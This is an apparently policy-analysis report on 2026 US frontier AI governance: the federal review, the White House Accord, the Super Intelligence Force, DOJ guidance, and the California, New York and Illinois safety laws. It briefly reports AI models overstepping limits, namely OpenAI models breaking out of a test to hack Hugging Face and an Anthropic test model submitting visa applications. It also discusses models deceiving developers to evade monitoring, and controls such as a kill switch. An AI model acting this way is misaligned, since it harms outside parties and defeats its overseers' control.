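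Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the review is nevertheless voluntary "in name only". He made the case at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center, and used "de facto licensing" again in the title of his October article for Lawfare. In his view, the shutdown of Anthropic's models implicitly threatened every other developer, and OpenAI had it in mind when it agreed two weeks later to hold back GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached a similar conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

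Conner claims that the president now determines what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. The evidence for these claims varies:

- Standards. The classified threshold determines which models qualify for review. None of the leaked accounts describes a standard that a model has to pass before release, so this claim has little support so far.
- Early access. The order gives the government a part in choosing partners, and Altman's reported remark suggests that officials approved GPT-5.6's customers individually. Nothing similar has emerged about Astra or Argon.
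- Release dates. GPT-5.6 is good evidence for this claim. OpenAI gave up the launch it had planned, said publicly that it was unhappy about it, and expanded access after officials agreed. For Astra and Argon, there is no public evidence that the government delayed anything.

Conner also calls the export restrictions on Anthropic a stark contradiction of section 3(c). The restrictions did conflict with the cooperative approach Trump had announced. Legally, though, the clause only prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power. It does not take away their powers under other laws, and Commerce relied on export law. Section 3(c) therefore does not guarantee that the government will never block a model.

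The administration says companies cooperate because the arrangement suits them, and some evidence supports this. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April, before any order existed, and developers have their own reasons to let defenders use a dangerous model first. A month of government testing can fit into preparations a company would make anyway. Developers of open models can also ignore the process entirely, which would be strange in a real licensing scheme. In October, the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* found investors and founders celebrating the government's hands-off policy.

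But most of those founders do not build frontier models. The few companies that do have good reason to agree to a request even when they think it is wrong. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. The head of BIS had given developers a similar warning at the July hearing on the Anthropic letter.

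"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but on present evidence it is too strong for the system as a whole. In one respect the arrangement is worse for developers than a license, because they cannot read the criteria, receive a decision or challenge it in court, as a license applicant normally can. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

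Whether the review is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses it. No developer of a leading closed model is known to have refused since the framework was finished. Anthropic's experience in June does not show what would happen, because the government had reportedly helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If that is right, Anthropic lost access to its market after cooperating, so developers cannot count on the review to protect them.

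## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The government kept its June framework secret, but the next set of voluntary promises was public. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of commitments on how the companies will control and audit their own models. The Accord binds, at most, the companies that signed it. It does not define the models it covers, whereas the similar promises President Biden obtained in July 2023 defined them by comparison with the best models on the market.

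### The July 2023 commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, were the first to make promises. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple later brought the total to 16. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, they promised to have insiders and outsiders test the security of their systems, make progress on sharing information, and develop technology for detecting AI-generated content.

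Where a promise concerned particular models, it covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models that a new one had to surpass. It included no test of overall power, and it left the word "current" open to two readings:

- If "current" meant July 2023, the reference point never moves, and the promises cover every later model that beats GPT-4. By 2026 that would include many small, cheap models.
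- If the reference point moves with the market, the promises cover only a model that beats everything already released, and a close second is left out.

The evidence on compliance is thin and mostly comes from 2024. FedScoop cites a review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity, insider threats, research on risks to society, and watermarks for AI-generated material. The companies had done less to report publicly on what their systems could do or to give outsiders a way to report flaws. Google and Salesforce published updates on their own progress. FedScoop notes that it is unclear whether the companies did any of this because of the pledge.

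The companies seem to have best kept the promises that served their own interests. Guarding against theft protects a developer's most valuable property, while a frank report on a model's dangers mainly helps other people. When FedScoop asked the 16 companies in late 2024 whether they would keep their promises under Trump, only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

### The four layers of the Accord

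Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Accord. All of them except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments, as had Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the Accord. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

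The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord most fully. The signers agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". The first refers to a model's alignment, or how closely it behaves as its developer intends.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the Accord leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways | How capable a model must be before the company has to act, and what it must then do |
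| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's independence from the people building the model, and whether it can stop a training run or a release |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls operate as intended | Who qualifies, how much access they get, how often they check and who sees the results |
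| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed | What makes a director independent, and what the committee must do about a bad report |

The first layer improves on the June framework in one respect, since its controls apply from training onward and should cover even a model that the developer never releases. Such controls might have helped when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. However, each company decides what counts as "unintended" access. In a cybersecurity test, the developer wants the model to hack something, and the danger is that it attacks the wrong target.

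The audit has a more basic weakness, because the auditor compares a company's controls with the company's own intentions. Suppose a developer uses software to flag suspicious requests, and its written policy requires staff to read one flag in every hundred. If staff do so, an auditor can truthfully report that the controls operate as intended, even though nobody reads the other 99. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against standards that the company did not write.

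The signers promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors firmer criteria to audit against. But the signers are competitors agreeing on how to run their businesses. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

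### Which models?

The Accord's opening refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but the signers did not define a frontier model by compute, test scores or anything else. The first layer refers only to a company's "models". A signer could therefore apply the controls to just its best system or to everything it makes, and claim to have kept its word either way.

The reference to deployment adds to the uncertainty. Crowell & Moring notes that far more companies deploy models than train them. A bank that runs its customer service on Claude deploys a frontier model but does not train one. Read literally, "training and deploying" excludes the bank, which has not signed in any case.

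In practice, the Accord covers only those who signed it. Its coverage differs from that of the June framework, which reportedly exempts open-weight models and might leave out Meta and SpaceX. The Accord does not exempt open-weight models, but the promise to monitor models during deployment is hard to keep when people run them on their own computers.

### The December schedule

The companies met administration officials on December 3, 2026, and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

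- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It will also announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by the same day to review its compliance with the Accord.

The government has announced no penalty for missing a date. The auditors start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and the board committees may meet before those standards exist, so there could be very little to examine in their first reviews.

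The Accord's schedule makes compliance easier to check. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's controls are "robust", but they can ask whether it has hired an auditor and who that auditor is. However, the published schedule does not commit the companies to release the auditor's findings. Public reporting was already among the weaker parts of the 2023 commitments.

### The Super Intelligence Force

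On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office and a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

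The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports. If the count starts on that day, it ends on February 12, 2027. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects:

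- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications;
- "model control and accountability".

The Force also has a working group on the Accord, run by Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Kupor said the Force would check how companies carry out the Accord, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. He said the Force's main job was more to develop standards from existing criminal and civil law than to assess what frontier models can do.

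Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But according to the White House, the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so their warning relies on the agencies' existing powers.

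On November 4, Michael promised that the Force would publish the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers "in the next week or two". He presented the list as a way to build public confidence and told a conference that the alternative was "535 legislators" writing a law that could "kill the industry", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. No such list is known to have appeared by early December, about two weeks after the end of that period.

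### The FTC and deceptive promises

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A company that breaks it may still face legal trouble, because several laws punish false statements, including those about voluntary promises.

The FTC has the most direct power. Federal law bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's usual test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

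Suppose a signer tells business customers in February that an independent auditor checks its models, but it has not hired one. A hospital choosing between two chatbots might well rely on that statement, so the FTC would have a fairly simple case. A case over the promise of "robust" controls would be much harder, because the company and the FTC could disagree in good faith about what the word requires. The companies' vague language therefore protects them from the FTC as well as from public criticism, though the December dates remove a little of that protection.

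The punishment may also be mild, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order against the conduct and can seek civil penalties if the company later violates the order.

Ferguson has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says it concerns potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and that the FTC will likely compel documents and testimony from executives. Ferguson has promised to enforce existing law strictly, but he has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win new regulations that work as an anti-competitive "moat". His two roles could conflict because he investigates AI companies as FTC chairman but depends on their cooperation as a vice chair of the Force.

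Arnold & Porter identifies other routes. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a public company misled investors about something important by departing from its commitment. Private parties could sue over deceptive practices. Customers and insurers could also write the four layers into their contracts, and these contracts would bind any supplier that accepted them, even if it had not signed the Accord.

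### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created a separate Super Intelligence Task Force in an October 13 memorandum and announced it on November 5. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities and deals with the Super Intelligence Force on the department's behalf. It also takes in the work of an AI task force announced in January. At its request, prosecutors are to notify it when they seek to open an AI case and before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review expects this to slow investigations somewhat and to give defense lawyers another office to approach.

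On December 3, the day the companies agreed on their schedule, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued guidance for prosecutors on judging how well a company polices its own use of AI. According to the Department of Justice (2026), it covers companies that develop, deploy or use the technology. The nine-page memorandum cites the Accord, and *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) reports that it calls the Accord "informative".

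The Accord has a small amount of legal weight because prosecutors investigating a company already consider whether its compliance program is well designed, has enough staff and authority, and works in practice. A signer that never set up its internal team could look worse on all of these points than one that did. Under the guidance they follow, prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious program even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. They also ask whether the company's records allow "a reliable account" of what its people and AI systems did. For example, they may ask whether it was reasonable to choose zero data retention, under which the model's provider does not store prompts and answers.

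But a company's compliance program usually matters only once prosecutors have an offense to investigate, and the guidance creates no new offenses. Blanche also wrote that the department would not be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Unexpected behavior by an AI system does not by itself make its developer a criminal. Prosecutors would have to show that responsible people had the state of mind the offense requires, such as knowing what the model was doing or, for some offenses, deliberately avoiding finding out. This would be hard to show if a model broke into another company's servers during a test and its developer had not expected it.

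Legal experts have raised the same doubt about relying on existing law in general, because legislators did not write anti-hacking or product liability laws with AI models in mind. The False Claims Act, which Blanche's guidance mentions, may fit some cases better. It lets the government recover money from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. That could include a contractor that lied about its safety controls to get paid.

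### A legal definition of "super intelligence"

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which makes "super intelligence" the government's new name for AI, the same day as the Accord. For now, the term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This covers spam filters as well as GPT-6 Astra, so the new name doesn't single out frontier models.

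Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to send him proposed legislation with a new definition of "super intelligence". Kratsios had to consider whether it should modify, expand or replace the old definition, and which other statutes would need to change.

If Congress adopted a definition of AI limited to the most capable systems, federal law might gain a general definition of frontier AI. But other statutes rely on the present definition, and if the new one replaced it, they might no longer apply to ordinary software such as a program that ranks job applicants. A broad definition would avoid that problem, but federal law would still lack a general definition of frontier AI.

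Kratsios is not known to have delivered the proposal, and no version is known to have been published by early December. The order does not require publication, so he may have sent it to Trump privately. The Justice Department's December 3 guidance, issued five days after the deadline, still referred to the old statutory definition. This is only weak evidence that the proposal was late, because only Congress can change the statute, and prosecutors would have to use the old definition until it does, even if the proposal had arrived on time.

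### The case for self-regulation and the case against

Supporters of self-regulation point out that developers know their own models best and can change their practices faster than Congress can change a law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told reporters that the Accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Government pressure can also make a voluntary system stricter over time, and the signers wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn their four steps into law.

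In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects the six companies to form a self-regulatory organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Clayton oversaw FINRA when he led the Securities and Exchange Commission. But Nguyen argues that no one will trust the companies if they alone decide what safety means and who measures it. He wants the organization to admit government laboratories, public interest groups, and companies that use AI in finance and health care, and to let these members appeal to a government overseer when the developers reject their advice.

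The comparison with FINRA is useful, but it supports regulation at least as much as self-regulation. Federal law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. FINRA's rules need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI developer can decline to sign the Accord, as Microsoft and Amazon did, or sign it and later withdraw.

Critics doubt that promises can work while the companies are competing so intensely. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research institute at Harvard, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how the companies compete will reduce the risks. A developer that delays a model to fix a problem loses customers to rivals that do not, and the Accord does not protect it from that loss. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, adds that hacking incidents will have greater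 consequences as models improve.

Three days before the signing, the law professor Zephyr Teachout argued in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies were asking for their own regulator, an override of state laws and immunity from laws against collusion, and that all of these would free them from the law that applies to everyone else. The Accord grants none of them. Her general suspicion of special arrangements for AI still applies to the companies' regular meetings, because a standard that suits six large developers could burden a smaller one that had no part in writing it.

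The 2023 record gives some support to both sides. Companies appear to have improved their testing and security without a law, although perhaps for their own reasons. They did less well at telling the public what their systems could do. Neither the Accord nor its December schedule commits them to publish an audit, whereas Illinois's law will require yearly audits from 2028.

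## State frontier AI laws and the federal effort to override them

California, New York and Illinois had written some of the Accord's promises into law before the companies signed it. Their laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, and the states' attorneys general can seek penalties from developers that don't comply. All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order. President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried since 2025 to override state AI laws, but these three still stand.

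### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the bill would have required developers to run safety tests and that the technology industry lobbied intensely against it.

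Whether a model met the cost condition would have depended on the price of chips. At the 40 percent utilization that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, so it costs more than $100 million only if an H100 rents for more than about $1.43 an hour. If rental prices had fallen below that, the law would not have covered a new model trained with the same amount of computation.

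Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to regulating models by size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions.

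Newsom's first objection is sound, and Biden's order had partly addressed the problem by setting a much lower threshold for biological models. His second objection applies less well to this kind of danger, because a model that answers a shop's customer emails could also help someone else make a pathogen. The shop's harmless use is little evidence that the model is safe. Newsom was open to state regulation, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

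Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A badly placed threshold does less harm if companies above it must publish documents than if they must change their products. The legislature also conceded Newsom's first point in its findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may someday pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

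### Whom SB 53 covers

California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, builds its categories on one another:

- A foundation model is an AI model with a broad training data set, a design meant for "generality of output", and the ability to adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train.
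- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Unlike Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, these contain no condition about dangerous abilities.

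SB 53's total includes the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The legislature did not say why it counted the later stages, but two reasons are fairly obvious: they can add dangerous skills, and excluding them would let a developer stop its first run just below the threshold and do the rest afterwards. Counting them also settles a case that BIS's 2024 reporting proposal left unclear, in which two separate runs pass the threshold only when added together. SB 53 does not mention the operations another model uses to write training data, which the January 2025 export rule counted in some cases.

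If a start-up lightly fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the new model is arguably a frontier model too, because the original run counts. The start-up is probably not a frontier developer, though, because the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used". Illinois left those words out of its definition, so a start-up there has a weaker argument.

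According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill to $500 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

Revenue is easier to verify than training compute, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars but sold nothing is not a large frontier developer, however capable its model. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory can qualify because it belongs to a large supermarket chain. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2026 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2027.

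### The two levels of duty

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | No duty | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it yearly |
| Report on each new model | Publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, with a way to contact the developer | Summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part played by outside evaluators |
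| Use inside the company | No separate duty | Send the state summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents | Nothing further |
| Honesty | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework |
| Employees | Do not punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Provide an anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it |

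The framework is the most important of these. It must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. SB 53 does not prescribe the content of the framework, so a developer may set its own danger thresholds, but a developer that breaks its published framework violates state law.

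A developer that breaks a promise in its framework risks a penalty, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little. The developer can also weaken the framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, a company that wants to skip the outside testing its framework requires before every major release can delete that requirement and explain why.

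The reports on internal use cover models that Trump's June 2026 framework does not, because the federal review applies only when a developer plans to release a model. A large developer that keeps a powerful model for its own research must still send California summaries of the risk assessments it makes. These reports are exempt from public records requests.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

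SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
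- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The wording about human oversight narrows the second item considerably. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down hospitals and directed the attack at every step, the incident might well fall outside that item even if it killed a hundred people. The federal order of June 2026, by contrast, tests a model's cyber capability whether or not a person is in charge. SB 53 also excludes information publicly available in similar form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and losses in a company's share value.

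Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
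- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first item is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the country's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under that item until someone was hurt.

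OpenAI's accident of July 2026, in which its models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, is another hard case. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The incident would probably be reportable only under the fourth item, and only if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. The exception for tests might not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. A model that escaped through an unguarded route without deceiving anyone would not meet the definition, even though its developer had lost control of it.

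### Penalties and the yearly review

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, so publicity may deter more than the fine. Only large frontier developers face this penalty. Smaller frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do either. Their safety staff can still sue over retaliation.

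California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether the test for coverage is simple, whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align the definitions with federal ones where that suits the law's purposes. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays at 10^26 unless the legislature changes it.

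### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill's original test used 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, the same as SB 1047's.

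Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19 on the condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces part of her approval memo, in which she called for a new state office to receive incident reports. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it closely follows SB 53. Alston & Bird had given March 19 as the original effective date, so the unamended law may technically have been in force for eight days.

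Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The table draws on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
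| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
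| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

The 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which can be well before it has confirmed one.

New York and Illinois also bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement lists the developer's owners, offices and contacts. Neither law lets officials refuse a statement because they consider the model unsafe, so the requirement is not a safety license. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

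New York's new office can also write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as disclosure of what a developer did after an incident. California left such changes to its legislature.

Illinois went furthest by requiring each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

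The Illinois audit's main advantage over the Accord's audits is publication. Like them, however, it mostly compares a company's conduct with rules the company wrote.

### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the auditors themselves, neither of which is limited to frontier models. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an organization needs to comply with state law.

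Registered auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes these as, in effect, super-auditors who can judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says one aim of SB 813 is that industry should not "simply grade its own homework".

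California regulates frontier AI auditors, but for now neither these two laws nor SB 53 requires anyone to commission an audit. A developer might still want one because, according to Mondaq, an audit can help reduce liability for harm under one of the two laws.

On September 18 Newsom signed an order to extend the system. It brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws. It also raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch", but both remain plans.

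### Compliance so far

Developers have begun to publish the documents SB 53 requires. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework written for it. The legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law was not a large change for them, but it made their promises enforceable.

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating triggered safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The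 two sides disagreed about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written, and a state prosecutor would have the same difficulty interpreting it.

California's Attorney General is not known to have brought any case under SB 53. It is unclear whether developers have reported any incidents, since the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing anonymized yearly totals in January 2027.

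### The moratorium and the December order

In May 2025, before any of these laws existed, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, but on July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. Supporters of preemption tried to include it in the annual defense bill that autumn but failed.

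President Trump then acted alone. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, took several approaches:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws, on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise unlawful.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of burdensome state laws. The list had to include any that force models to alter truthful answers or force companies to make disclosures in violation of the Constitution.
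- States on the list could lose some federal broadband funding.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

The list had to include two categories, and only the second could plausibly cover the frontier laws, because those laws require disclosures but do not control a model's output to users. Commerce is not known to have published the list.

Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following year. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 again urged Congress to override burdensome state laws. Congress has passed none of the frontier AI bills introduced since then, whether or not they would override state law.

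### Could the laws survive a lawsuit?

No known lawsuit challenges SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The developer xAI sued California in December 2025 over a different law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data.

The federal government's argument about interstate commerce looks weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though almost all the farmers it affected were in other states. Like that law, the frontier laws apply equally to local and outside companies. To argue that federal law already overrides them, the government would need a statute or a valid regulation that conflicts with them. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and an executive order cannot take the place of one.

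Free speech is a more serious ground for a legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. The court found that those parts probably compelled the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make a similar argument about having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that its AI law requires factual information about a product's safety. The confidential incident reports seem easier to defend than the published frameworks.

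The three laws also defer to federal rules in some cases. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. The Accord would be unlikely to qualify, since it sets no rules for reporting incidents.

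### One national rule or state laws

The argument for a single national rule starts from the fact that developers release the same model everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have set "a de facto national compliance standard", which people in the other 47 states had no vote on. From January 2027, a developer may have to report one serious incident to four offices in three states, under two different deadlines. The federal government also has classified cyber tests and intelligence about foreign threats that a state emergency office presumably lacks.

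The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, argued that SB 813 and AB 1405 would add to fragmentation because California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Auditors may soon face different rules in California and Illinois, so the argument has some force for them. It is weaker for the core of the frontier laws, because all three states use the same compute threshold, the same revenue test and nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three.

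Most defenders of state laws do not oppose a national rule. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the auditing laws, and OpenAI, which supported both laws, wants Congress to adopt mandatory requirements based on capability. They argue that states should act until Congress does. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes Washington as "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

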